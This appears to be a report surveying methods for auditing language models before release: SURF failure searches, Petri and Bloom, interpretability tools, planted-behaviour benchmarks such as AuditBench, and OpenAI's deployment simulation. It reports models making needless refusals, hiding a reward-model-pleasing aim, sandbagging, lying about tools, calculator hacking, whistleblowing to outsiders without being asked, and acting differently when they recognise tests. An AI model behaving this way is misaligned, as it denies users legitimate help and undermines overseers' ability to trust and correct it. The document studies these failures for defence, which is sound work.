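If none of the kept prompts has a particular attribute, that attribute gets a weight of zero and the search cannot return to it. Each search therefore settles on a few kinds of prompt, so the team typically ran 15 in parallel to cover more kinds. With up to 20 rounds each, the 15 searches could produce up to 108,000 prompts in total, although scores usually stopped rising after 5 to 15 rounds.

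The searches turned up odd behaviour in every model the team tested. Claude Opus 4.5 treated a message from a parent who had accidentally locked a child in a room as a riddle, and answered that the boy was a donkey. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to help with an ordinary programming task, apparently because the function names mentioned invoices and vouchers. The table shows how many of the 75 final results of each search violated the standard:

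| Model | Needless refusal | Wrong contradiction | Cold analysis | Needless code | Needless mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 52% | 12% | 28% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 39% | 91% | 15% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1% | 9% | 39% | 32% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 100% | 23% | 63% | 0% | 4% |
| Gemini 3 | 13% | 12% | 88% | 12% | 8% |
| Grok 4.1 mini | 100% | 13% | 60% | 4% | 24% |
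| Tülu 3 | 97% | 85% | 100% | 47% | 13% |

"Cold analysis" means working on a problem while ignoring, for instance, the user's distress.

The search keeps the worst answers it finds, so these percentages don't measure how often a model fails in use. Suppose a search tried 108,000 ordinary prompts and returned the 75 worst answers. A model that fails on one prompt in 1,000 would produce about 108 failures, so all 75 results would be failures. The same would be true of a model that fails on one prompt in ten, a hundred times as often. A model that fails on one in 10,000 would produce about 11 failures, or 14% of the results. SURF also steers towards failures, so it can reach 100% with a model that fails too rarely for this simpler search to do so.

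A low percentage is also hard to interpret, because it may mean that the behaviour is rare or that the search did not find the prompts that trigger it. The team gives both explanations for the low scores in mathematics. GPT-5.1 scored 0% for needless code, yet in one of the team's examples it answers a list of plans for sunny, rainy and snowy days with a Python program.

To check that the failures were repeatable, the team took the top 45 prompts from each of nine searches, reworded each one 20 times without changing its substance, and sampled 100 answers to every version. Except in the mathematics search, the prompts generally still caused the failure tens of percent of the time, and rewording lowered the rate only slightly. The failures are therefore repeatable for prompts of that kind, but the test doesn't show how often users write them. Failures became much less frequent when the team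 added the system prompts (standing instructions placed before a conversation) that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models. A developer should run the search with the instructions that users' conversations will include, and also without them if customers can leave them out.

### Models that play the user

SURF sends one prompt and reads one answer. Some failures appear only in a longer exchange, or when a model can act through tools such as email. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes a program that tests for these failures using an auditor model, a target model and a grader model. A person writes seed instructions, usually a paragraph describing a scenario and what to probe. The auditor then writes the target's system prompt, plays the user and invents the results of any tools the target calls. If the target refuses something, the auditor can return to an earlier point in the conversation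 and try another approach. When the conversation ends, the grader picks out the relevant passages and scores it from 1 to 10 on 36 dimensions, such as deceiving the user.

In an open-ended audit, Anthropic tested 14 models with 111 seed instructions. In some conversations, the model worked inside a fictional company and found evidence of wrongdoing, and some models reported it to outsiders without being asked. After reading the conversations, the researchers listed possible causes and varied them one at a time to test them. In one version, the company was dumping clean water into the ocean and described this as harmless in its documents. Models reported the company less often in this version, but some still did, which suggests they were responding partly to the story's resemblance to wrongdoing.

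Petri's average scores depend heavily on which scenarios people chose to include, so they are mainly useful for comparing models. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a companion tool for measuring a single behaviour. The user describes the behaviour, and a model writes out what it would look like, invents many scenarios that might provoke it, and plays them out with the target. A grader then scores every conversation, and the main result is the share that score 7 or more out of 10. Unlike SURF, Bloom counts all its conversations, not only the worst. But it designs its scenarios to provoke the behaviour, so this share doesn't measure how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use either.

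To test Bloom, the team instructed Claude models to behave in ten odd ways, such as flattering users or becoming more cheerful as a conversation went on, and hid the instructions from the grader. For nine of the ten behaviours, Bloom clearly distinguished the instructed models from the same models without the instructions. The exception was self-promotion. The team read the conversations and found that the ordinary model promoted itself about as often as the instructed one. Because these behaviours came from explicit instructions, they may be easier to detect than patterns learned in training.

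Both tools have since moved to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026) dates the handover and the third version of Petri to May 2026. Anthropic says it has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the current version includes more than 170 seed instructions and 38 scoring dimensions, and conversations run for up to 30 turns. Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom* describes a version of Bloom that runs on Petri's auditor and target, and advises users to publish the full configuration with any result because a different configuration produces different scenarios.

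### Comparing a new model with its predecessor

A model that has passed its tests may change when developers fine-tune it again, and repeating the whole audit each time is expensive. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2025) proposes a quicker check. The auditor sends the same prompts to the old and new models, and a scoring program rates each answer from 0 to 1 on a trait such as toxicity. The auditor then uses a statistical test to check whether the scores have changed.

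The test works like a gambler betting that the model is different. The gambler starts with a wealth of 1, and each prompt multiplies it by

1 + φ(b) − φ(b′),

where b is the old model's score and b′ the new one's. φ is a small network whose output always lies between −½ and ½, and the auditor keeps training it on earlier prompts to make the wealth grow. If the model has not changed, φ(b) and φ(b′) are equal on average. The expected multiplier is then 1, and the chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The auditor can therefore look at the result after every prompt and stop as soon as the wealth reaches 20, with at most a 5% risk of a false alarm. Ordinary significance tests don't allow such repeated checks, because each one adds another chance of a false alarm.

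For example, suppose 7% of the old model's answers are toxic and 11% of the new model's are. Let φ be 0.1 for a harmless answer and −0.1 for a toxic one. If only the new model's answer is toxic, the wealth grows by a factor of 1.2. This happens on 0.93 × 0.11 ≈ 10.2% of prompts if the two models' answers are independent. If only the old model's answer is toxic, which happens on about 6.2% of prompts, the wealth shrinks by a factor of 0.8. The average growth in its logarithm is

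0.102 × log 1.2 + 0.062 × log 0.8 ≈ 0.0047,

so it takes about 630 prompts to reach 20.

Richter and colleagues removed the safety training from three open models by fine-tuning, and saved ten versions of each. For Llama 3, the test detected even the versions closest to the original almost 80% of the time within 2,000 prompts, and needed fewer prompts for versions that had changed more. False alarms stayed below 5% when they compared each original model with itself. Harmless fine-tuning also shifts scores a little, so the auditor can choose a tolerance ε and divide each multiplier by exp(ε) to avoid flagging small changes.

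The test compares only the overall spread of scores, so it misses changes that cancel out, such as more lists in English answers and correspondingly fewer in French ones. Running the test separately for each language would reveal that shift. The test also can't reveal a fault that both models share.

### What a search can miss

Someone has to specify what each of these tools looks for. SURF needs a written standard, Bloom needs a behaviour, and the comparison test needs a scoring program. A search for needless refusals will not reveal that a model invents links. The sign of this problem is that the tools find nothing in any listed category, but people notice strange answers when they read transcripts or use the model. Petri reduces the problem by including broad scoring dimensions, such as whether a conversation needs attention. But Anthropic reports that models are poor at inventing realistic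 scenarios, so people still have to supply the ideas. The training data is a good source of such ideas. SURF's attributes came from Tülu 3's data, and developers could extract attributes from their own data or write a standard for each suspicious correlation they have flagged through inspection or forecasting.

Graders also make mistakes, as shown when two graders disagree or when one grader scores the same conversation differently on a second pass. Anthropic found a correlation of 0.75 to 0.85 between repeated scores from the same grader. GPT-5 rated OpenAI's models as less misaligned than other graders did. In SURF, Claude Opus 4.5 helped grade the answers and was also one of the models tested. It is unclear whether this contributed to its low scores.

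The written standard itself can be wrong. In one example from SURF's standard for wrong contradictions, a user asks when Eli Whitney invented the light bulb and the model denies that he did. The standard classes this denial as a significant failure, although it is correct. A grader that follows the example would penalise a model for correcting a user's mistake.

People should score a sample of conversations by hand before trusting a grader. When Gupta and colleagues did this for 40 conversations, Claude Opus 4.1's scores correlated with theirs at 0.86, the highest of the 11 graders they tested. They had refined the grader's instructions partly by studying the errors of Claude models, so other models might have done better with instructions written for them. They also advise against using Bloom to check whether code works or a proof is right, because the grader may not be able to tell; running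 the code is a better test of whether it works.

A single exchange can't reveal a behaviour that builds up slowly. SURF would have missed the model instructed to grow more cheerful over a conversation, for example. Developers can detect such effects by running the same scenarios at several lengths and comparing the scores. But longer conversations don't always reveal more. Claude models favoured themselves less often as conversations grew longer, because they had a chance to take back a biased first answer. The choice of auditor also affects the scores. When GPT-5 played the user, the increasingly cheerful model and the ordinary one scored about one point apart, compared with about six points for the other auditors.

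Finally, a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it would in use. Sometimes it writes this in its reasoning, but it could also recognise a test without mentioning it. Petri's simulated users gave many clues that the conversations were tests. They used the word "curious" 233 times as often as people do when they chat with models, and asked 5.8 times as many questions.

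Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added more realistic seed instructions and a filter that makes the auditor rewrite implausible messages. Together these roughly halved the rate at which Claude models said they were being tested. The filter is off by default in the current version. The two changes also placed opportunities to misbehave later in the conversation and among ordinary material, where some models missed them. A fall in misbehaviour after such a change may therefore only mean that the model didn't notice the opportunity.

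Giving the auditor real deployment materials makes audits more realistic than improving its imitations does. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code. A grader then compared each audit with a real coding session and tried to identify the test. It chose wrongly 32.8% of the time, up from 4.6%; random guessing would be wrong 50% of the time. The tested model's rate of cheating did not change significantly in the more realistic audits. Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish* describes an add-on that goes further by running the target model inside the actual software that customers use, with that software's own instructions and tools.

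An unusual task can reveal that a scenario is a test even when its surroundings are realistic. When Kissane and colleagues tested a scenario in which the model could prevent its own shutdown, using real materials alone made the audit only slightly harder to recognise. Rewriting the scenario in more detail helped more, but the grader still identified most of the tests. It also tended to misclassify real conversations as tests when users had made harmful requests.

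## Looking inside a trained model, and testing whether audits work

The searches described so far rely only on a model's answers, so they miss any pattern that their prompts don't trigger. Auditors who examine the model's internal activity may find signs of a pattern without knowing what triggers it. Because such signs are easy to misread, researchers also plant known patterns in models and check whether auditors can find them.

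### Heat maps and the horse classifier

An early way to look inside image models was the heat map, which colours each part of a picture by how much it contributed to the model's answer. *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin et al., 2019) used heat maps to examine a classifier that recognised horses well in a standard collection of photographs. The maps often highlighted a copyright tag in the corner of the picture instead of the horse. About a fifth of the horse pictures had this tag, and the classifier had learned to use it to identify horses. The classifier no longer recognised the horse when the researchers removed the tag, and it called a car a horse when they pasted the tag onto a picture of one. The held-out test had not revealed the problem because its horse pictures carried the same tag.

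Some kinds of heat map are less informative. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and redrew the maps. A map that explains what the network has learned should change completely. Some did, but maps from a method called guided backpropagation barely changed. They traced the outlines of objects, much as a simple edge-detecting filter would, so they looked convincing but revealed little about the network.

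The horse finding is sound because Lapuschkin and colleagues confirmed it by editing pictures. Newer methods need the same two checks: a comparison with a model that can't have learned the pattern, and an experiment that changes the suspected cause.

### Comparing activity before and after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on a narrow subject can change a model's activity even when it reads about something else. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, used this to infer the content of fine-tuning data they treated as unknown. They ran the original and the fine-tuned model on 10,000 passages of unrelated text and recorded the middle layer's hidden states for the first five tokens. At each of the five positions they averaged the difference:

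δ = average of (h_after − h_before).

One way to read δ is to convert it into the words it most resembles. The other is to add a multiple of δ to the fine-tuned model's activity while it answers ordinary prompts, which exaggerates whatever the fine-tuning added. With this addition, when a model trained on risky financial advice was asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it responded by promoting high-growth stocks.

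The team gave these readings to an agent, a language model that works through a task in steps, and asked it to describe the fine-tuning of 33 models. A grader scored each description from 1 to 5. A score of 2 generally meant that the agent had found the broad subject.

| What the agent could use | Models scored 2 or more | Models scored 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| The comparison and five questions | 91% | 30% |
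| The comparison alone | 82% | 24% |
| 50 questions, no comparison | 39% | 1% |

One of the models had acquired a preference for cats from training only on number sequences. The comparison produced the words "cat" and "kitty", and the agent identified the preference without asking the model any questions.

To find out why the traces are so clear, the team removed them. They replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activity that lies along δ with the original model's:

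h′ = h_after − [δ·(h_after − h_before) / ‖δ‖²] δ.

This made all three tested models worse at predicting their fine-tuning data and two of them better at predicting ordinary text. The result suggests a form of overfitting. Every fine-tuning example shared a subject, so the models learned to keep that subject active constantly.

The method therefore works poorly when the data is varied. Adding one ordinary text for every ten fine-tuning examples weakened the traces considerably. With equal amounts of each, the agents' average score no longer exceeded 2. Broad chat training left little or no trace. The comparison can help a developer check a customer's narrow fine-tune, but is unlikely to explain a general update built from hundreds of datasets.

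### Reading concepts with a sparse autoencoder

An auditor can use a sparse autoencoder to list the concepts that become active when the model runs on some prompts, then look for any that seem out of place. This method doesn't require an earlier version of the model.

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a model that added chocolate to recipes where it made no sense, such as an omelette. Its training had taught it that reward models, which score answers in reinforcement learning, favour recipes with chocolate. Searching the training data for text similar to the omelette recipe found only more recipes. The autoencoder showed that concepts about errors in reward models were active alongside the cooking concepts. The researchers then switched these concepts on and off and found that they caused the model to add chocolate.

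That last step matters because an active concept may have no effect on the answer. The auditor also has to recognise which concepts are suspicious, and can miss the important one in a long list.

### Training a model to report what it has learned

Models can sometimes describe behaviours they learned in training, but not reliably. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained them to do it better. They made several hundred copies of one base model, M, and gave nearly all of them a known behaviour, such as adding mistakes when asked to fix spelling. They then trained a single adapter, a small addition to the parameters, that works with every copy. If Δᵢ is the change that gave copy i its behaviour, bᵢ is a description of that behaviour and A is the adapter, training adjusts A to raise the average of

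log p(bᵢ | question, M + Δᵢ + A).

The same adapter A has to produce a different description for each copy, so it needs to draw on whatever Δᵢ changed in that copy. A round of preference training then favoured accurate descriptions over invented ones. Once the adapter is trained, auditors can use it to question any new fine-tune of the same base model.

The team tested it on an open replica of the model that liked chocolate, which had 52 such habits. Across 100 questions, the model's answers revealed 16 of them with the adapter and two without it. But the answers never mentioned trying to please reward models, which was the reason for all the habits. The team also tested the adapter on nine models trained to answer harmful requests written in code. For seven of them, it revealed at least once that the model complied with harmful requests, but the answers never mentioned the code.

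The main weakness is false reports. Used on models without the behaviours it was trained on, the adapter tends to claim those behaviours anyway. On two models trained to underperform deliberately, 33.0% of its answers mentioned something of the kind, but so did 15.8% of its answers on models with other faults. If one audited model in ten had this fault, a single such answer would raise the probability only from 10% to about 19%:

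(0.1 × 0.330) / (0.1 × 0.330 + 0.9 × 0.158) ≈ 0.19.

The adapter is also worse at reporting behaviours already in the base model. It correctly reported two planted behaviours 22% and 26% of the time when they came from later fine-tuning, but only 8% and 10% of the time when the base model already had them. It is therefore more likely to miss patterns learned in pretraining.

### Anthropic's blind auditing game

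To judge any of these methods, researchers need a model whose hidden pattern they already know. The chocolate-loving model came from an exercise Anthropic published in March 2025. Its researchers invented 52 errors that reward models might make, including favouring chocolate. Training documents taught Claude 3.5 Haiku that reward models make these errors, and further training taught it to exploit 47 of them. The model then exploited the other five as well. Nothing links the 52 errors except the model's belief that they earn high scores, so the researchers concluded that it had acquired a general aim of pleasing reward models. They also trained it not to admit this aim.

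Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how it had acquired its habits. Their access to the model and its data varied, and one team could not see the training data. After a period of open investigation, every team was told about one of the 52 behaviours and had to explain its cause and list other behaviours with the same cause.

Three teams succeeded, and the one without access to the training data failed. Each successful team found the small part of the data that described the reward models' errors, and could then read the full list there or ask the model for it. The fastest team needed 90 minutes of one researcher's time. That researcher prompted the model with a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours and searched the active concepts in a sparse autoencoder, which led to the documents describing the errors.

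Anthropic later found the documents equally well by using the same sentence in an ordinary search of the training data, which ranked documents by similarity of meaning. The autoencoder was therefore unnecessary for that step, and the result did not prove, as it first seemed to, that the autoencoder could extract knowledge the model was hiding. It was still useful for explaining the omelette, which the search could not do.

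The game is good evidence that auditors should have the training data, but it involved only one model and four teams, so it is weak evidence about which tool is best. Anthropic also cautions that a real model's faults may not be traceable to a small set of documents.

### AuditBench

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an agent that can repeat an audit many times. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery, a hidden preference for Russia's interests, and inventing citations about AI safety. They planted each behaviour using either example conversations or documents describing it, then used either a weaker or a stronger method to train the models not to confess, producing 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

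The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools and ended each audit with ten guesses. An audit counted as a success if any guess matched the planted behaviour, which is a generous standard.

| What the agent could use besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Having the model continue plain text, with many openings written by a helper model | 58.0% |
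| Having the model write the user's messages, in many settings written by a helper model | 53.2% |
| Starting the model's answers for it, with many openings written by a helper model | 51.6% |
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| The same three techniques without a helper model | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries of Petri conversations | 30.9% |
| Altering the model's activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The best tool owes its rank to its results on models trained on documents. It succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of audits on the two groups of these models, which implies only about 31% on those trained on conversations. This is probably because a model trained on documents about its own behaviour tends to reproduce them when it continues plain text.

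Tools that read or alter the model's activity gave mixed results. Five such tools raised the average audit success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that were trained on documents and given the weaker concealment training. They lowered it by almost four percentage points on models given the stronger concealment training. Audits were least successful on models given the stronger training and trained on example conversations, where they succeeded 22.2% of the time on average and no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

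A tool can provide the right evidence without helping the agent. In a model that opposed AI regulation, a sparse autoencoder showed concepts about governing AI. The agent followed them up and succeeded in 8 of 16 audits, up from 1. In models that cheated on programming tests, the autoencoder showed concepts about the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agent went on asking generic questions about puzzles and code. Petri's summaries helped the agent notice that a model gave in to users who were wrong (41 of 64 audits, up from 17). But it found a concern for animal welfare less often (37 of 64, down from 60), because it relied too much on the summaries.

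Shenoy and colleagues report that their adapter succeeds 59% of the time on this benchmark, compared with 53% for the next-best tool. The current version of *AuditBench* reports 58% for its own best tool, so Shenoy and colleagues probably used the models from before a correction, and it is uncertain whether the adapter still leads.

The correction concerned a pattern that nobody had planted. Sheshadri and colleagues scanned 11,060 audit transcripts for unplanted behaviour and found that some models wrote the user's reply after finishing their own answer. This happened in about 20% of the transcripts, nearly all from models with the stronger concealment training. The cause was a bug in the data for that training, where on average 11.2% of examples had a user's message in place of the assistant's answer. After the team corrected the data and retrained the models, the rate in the worst-affected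 model fell from 66.3% of responses to 0.6%. The audits had recorded a real unintended pattern, but the team noticed it only when they looked beyond the planted behaviours.

### Whether planted patterns are easier to find

The main objection to these exercises is that a planted pattern may be easier to find than one that arises in ordinary training. Researchers usually plant a behaviour by training the model briefly on a single subject, and before-and-after comparisons work best on that kind of training.

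In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the method used to plant a quirk in a model affects how easily an audit finds it. They trained 61 small models to each have one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, or bringing up submarines when discussing the military. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Otherwise, an audit might find the quirk more easily in some models just because those models showed it more often.

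The differences were still large. With one of the team's tools, an activation oracle (a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity), an investigator identified the quirk 41.1% of the time on average. The average was only 10.8% for a more realistic set of models, which the team made by mixing the quirk into the data for the model's original preference training. It was 16.3% for models that had picked up a quirk by learning from the answers of another model in which it had been planted.

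Which training method was easiest or hardest to audit depended on the quirk and the base model. Adding an equal amount of unrelated data made the quirk harder for the oracle to find in two of eight comparisons, easier in two, and made little difference in four. Minder and colleagues, however, had found that unrelated data reliably weakened the traces. The results may differ because some of the mixed models Minder's team trained had also learned the false facts less well, whereas Szablewski and colleagues kept the strength of the quirk constant.

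These models have only about a billion parameters, and none of the quirks is dangerous, so the percentages may not hold for large commercial models. But the results show that an audit's success on one model with a planted behaviour is weak evidence that it will succeed on another with the same behaviour.

Planting a pattern in a model can also make the pattern harder to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, examined models that follow a hidden rule when deciding, for instance, whether to buy a car. The original training had taught the models to answer only "yes" or "no", so they gave no reasons when asked. The team retrained 80 of them with a gentler method that preserved more of their general ability. A tool that converts internal activity into words was better at revealing the rule in models whose ability had improved more. This is a correlation, but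 it means that tests on damaged models can make a tool look worse than it is, as well as better.

Testing audit tools on behaviour that nobody planted gives a more direct answer. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, had one model read another's answers to real users' prompts and flag anything unexpected. The first model then edited the prompt to find the cause. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. When the function's inputs were named "a" and "b" instead of "max" and "min", it did so in 1 of 30, so the misleading names had caused the error.

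The team then gave an agent a conversation and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. Some agents could also use a sparse autoencoder, an activation oracle or a natural language autoencoder. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced the last of these, which is trained to describe internal activity in words from which the activity can be rebuilt. None of the three tools improved the agents' predictions over reading the conversation alone, and this held for two target models and three families of agent. The tools' output usually included both the feature and the behaviour but almost never how they were connected.

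The tools may still be useful for auditing, because this test asked agents to predict the effect of an edit rather than discover an unknown pattern, and most of the behaviours were simple mistakes. The agents could also only read the model's activity, not switch concepts off as Anthropic had done with the omelette. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that these tools provide only suggestive evidence about causes, and that reports should state what a reader could have learned from the conversation alone.

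The success rate on planted models also determines how reassuring a clean audit is. Let p be the chance that a model has a hidden fault before the audit, and d the chance that the audit finds such a fault. If there are no false alarms, the chance that a fault remains after a clean audit is

p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + 1 − p].

With p = 20%, a clean audit lowers the chance to about 10% if d is 58%, the rate for the best AuditBench tool, but only to about 16% if d is 22%, the average for the hardest group. The right value of d for a real model is unknown. A developer can roughly estimate it by using different training methods to plant several patterns in copies of its own model, then having auditors who don't know about the patterns search the copies with the tools they will use on the release.

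## Estimating how often a pattern will appear and deciding on release

A developer who has found a pattern, or has searched for one and found nothing, still has to estimate how often users will encounter it. SURF and Petri can't provide this estimate, because they steer towards failures or start from scenarios that people chose. The developer needs conversations that resemble real use, and the number of conversations limits what the developer can rule out.

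### What zero cases can rule out

Suppose a pattern appears in a share r of conversations, and a developer checks n independent conversations. The chance of finding no cases is

(1 − r)ⁿ ≈ e^(−rn).

This chance is about 5% when rn = 3. After checking n conversations without finding a case, the developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below

3/n.

Zero cases in 1,000 conversations are still consistent with a rate of 0.3%. To rule out a rate of 0.003%, the developer needs 3 / 0.00003 = 100,000 conversations with no cases. Even that rate may be too high for a serious failure. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that deployed language models process billions of queries a day, and a rate of 0.003% would produce 30,000 failures in every billion queries.

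Graders also miss cases. If a grader catches a share d of them, the bound rises to 3/(dn), so the sample needed doubles to 200,000 when the grader catches half the cases.

The bound assumes independent conversations, and a thousand near-identical requests from one customer's software tell the developer little more than one request would. It also applies to a single pattern that the grader was told to look for. An audit for unknown patterns needs a larger sample, because one odd answer among 100,000 is easy to overlook. OpenAI researchers planning such an audit assumed that it would reliably notice a new kind of misbehaviour only if the sample held at least ten cases, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds. The table applies their assumptions to a rate of 0.003%:

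| Aim, with 95% confidence | Cases the sample must contain on average | Conversations needed |
|---|---|---|
| At least one case of a known pattern | 3.0 | 100,000 |
| The same, with a grader that catches half | 6.0 | 200,000 |
| At least ten cases of one new pattern | 15.7 | 520,000 |
| At least ten cases of every new pattern, if there are up to ten | 20.0 | 670,000 |

The researchers used about 700,000 conversations, which put their threshold at 0.00286%.

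Measuring how often a pattern appears takes more data than ruling out a given rate. A count of k cases is uncertain by roughly 2√k either way, so a developer who finds 25 cases knows the rate only to within about 40%.

### Replaying recent conversations with the new model

The researchers describe their method, deployment simulation, in a paper of June 2026 by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. It has five steps:

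1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and discard the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next answer, in conditions as close as possible to real use.
3. Run an automated audit of these answers to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
4. Fix a grader's instructions for each kind of misbehaviour, old or new, and measure how often it occurs. This rate is the forecast.
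5. After release, apply the same graders to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

Because the users had real purposes, nobody has to imagine what they might ask. The method covers only one answer at a time, so it misses how that answer affects what the user does next. In preliminary experiments, though, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates.

The team tested the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. All the conversations came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The sample left out business customers, software that calls the models directly, and conversations with attached files, so the results give little evidence about those uses. Graders looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including hateful content and false claims to have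 finished a task.

### Good at direction, less good at rates

OpenAI's usual tests cover nine of the 20 categories and use "challenging prompts", which are real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Across three releases, true rates in these nine categories changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Deployment simulation predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92%), and the challenging prompts predicted seven (54%). Three of the challenging prompts' six misses were ties on extremist content, where neither the old nor the new model failed any test prompt. The prompts were too few or too easy to show a change that the simulation detected.

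Thirteen cases is a small number, and most of the comparison was retrospective. Only for GPT-5.4 did the team fix its forecasts before looking at the outcomes. The table gives some of those forecasts, in cases per 100,000 answers:

| Misbehaviour | Previous model, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
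| Presenting facts it had itself doubted | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast that GPT-5.4 would lie about its tools three times as often was very accurate, and a developer would have wanted to know it before release. But in the main test, deployment simulation did not beat the assumption that every rate would stay as it was under GPT-5.2. Williams and colleagues scored each forecast p against the K cases found in N answers by

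−[K·log p + (N − K)·log(1 − p)] / N,

where a lower score is better, and averaged over the 20 categories. The simulation scored better in 11 categories but worse on average (p = 0.66, when a value below 0.05 would have counted as support). Common behaviours dominate this average. The gain on lying about tools and the loss on doubted facts nearly cancelled out, and the loss on calculator hacking was almost as large as the whole remaining deficit.

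A forecast of "no change" is hard to beat when most rates barely change. In the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was more accurate than that forecast in eight. These larger changes matter most for a release decision, although a developer doesn't know in advance which categories will have them.

### The calculator that looked like a search

In calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, the model uses its web browser to do sums while behaving as though it had searched for something. The team later found the behaviour by running its automated audit on a simulated deployment of that model, so OpenAI could have known about it before release. This evidence is encouraging but limited, since it rests on one fairly common behaviour.

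Estimating its frequency in GPT-5.4 went badly. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find out why, the team had GPT-5.4 regenerate answers to its own users' conversations. Any difference from GPT-5.4's real answers then had to come from the simulated conditions, because the model and the conversations were the same. The full error is the product of two ratios:

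forecast / real rate = (forecast / rate on its own conversations) × (rate on its own conversations / real rate).

The first ratio reflects the change in what users were asking, and the second reflects the quality of the simulation. Most of the largest errors came from the simulation. If the simulated conditions had been perfect, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect that the simulation errors came mainly from a difference between the software that generated the simulated answers and the software that serves ChatGPT, which they have since corrected.

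A developer can run much the same check before release by having the current model regenerate its own recent answers. If GPT-5.2's simulated rate of calculator hacking had been far below its real rate of 11.0, the developer would have had reason to distrust the forecast for GPT-5.4.

### Models that recognise a test

A forecast is also misleading if the model behaves differently because it recognises a test. To measure this for GPT-5.2, Williams and colleagues asked a separate copy of the model to judge whether a conversation was a test. They also checked the model's written reasoning for statements that it was being tested and for "metagaming", meaning thoughts about how someone would score or oversee it.

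| | Real use | Deployment simulation | Tests for scheming | Tests for reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged to be a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 99.99% | 100% |
| Reasoning mentions being tested | 0.018% | 0.007% | 26.8% | 1.2% |
| Reasoning includes metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 61.9% | 76.0% |

The copy usually relied on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations it misclassified as tests came from users who were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

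Replayed conversations therefore avoid most of the problem, at least in chat. The last two rows of the table count only what the model wrote down, though, so they may understate its awareness.

A model's awareness that it is being tested also doesn't prove that it would behave well outside a test. The UK government's AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, often considered that its surroundings might be simulated. As Transformer reports, the institute added that in earlier security incidents, models from other companies had wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before taking real-world actions outside their task. An auditor shouldn't dismiss a failure because the model seemed to think it was in a test.

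### Agents that act through tools

Replaying a conversation is harder when the model edits files or contacts other systems. The files have usually changed since the original conversation, and an unreleased model acting on live systems might cause the harm the developer is trying to forecast. Williams and colleagues used a second language model to simulate the tools' replies. They gave it the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool replies and read-only access to network services. They then showed a grader a real session and a simulated one and asked which was real. The grader chose the simulated session 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing, compared with 11.6% when the simulator had none of these aids.

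The team had improved the simulator's and grader's instructions against each other over eight rounds, so a different grader might do better. The result also concerns realism, not forecast accuracy. OpenAI has nevertheless used the method in a release. It reports in its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra that, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

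### What outsiders can do with public conversations

Only the developer has recent private conversations. To see how well an outside auditor could do, Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 that users shared in return for free access to ChatGPT. They replayed 100,000 conversations with each of three models. On average, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The estimates were right about which of two models would misbehave more in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing.

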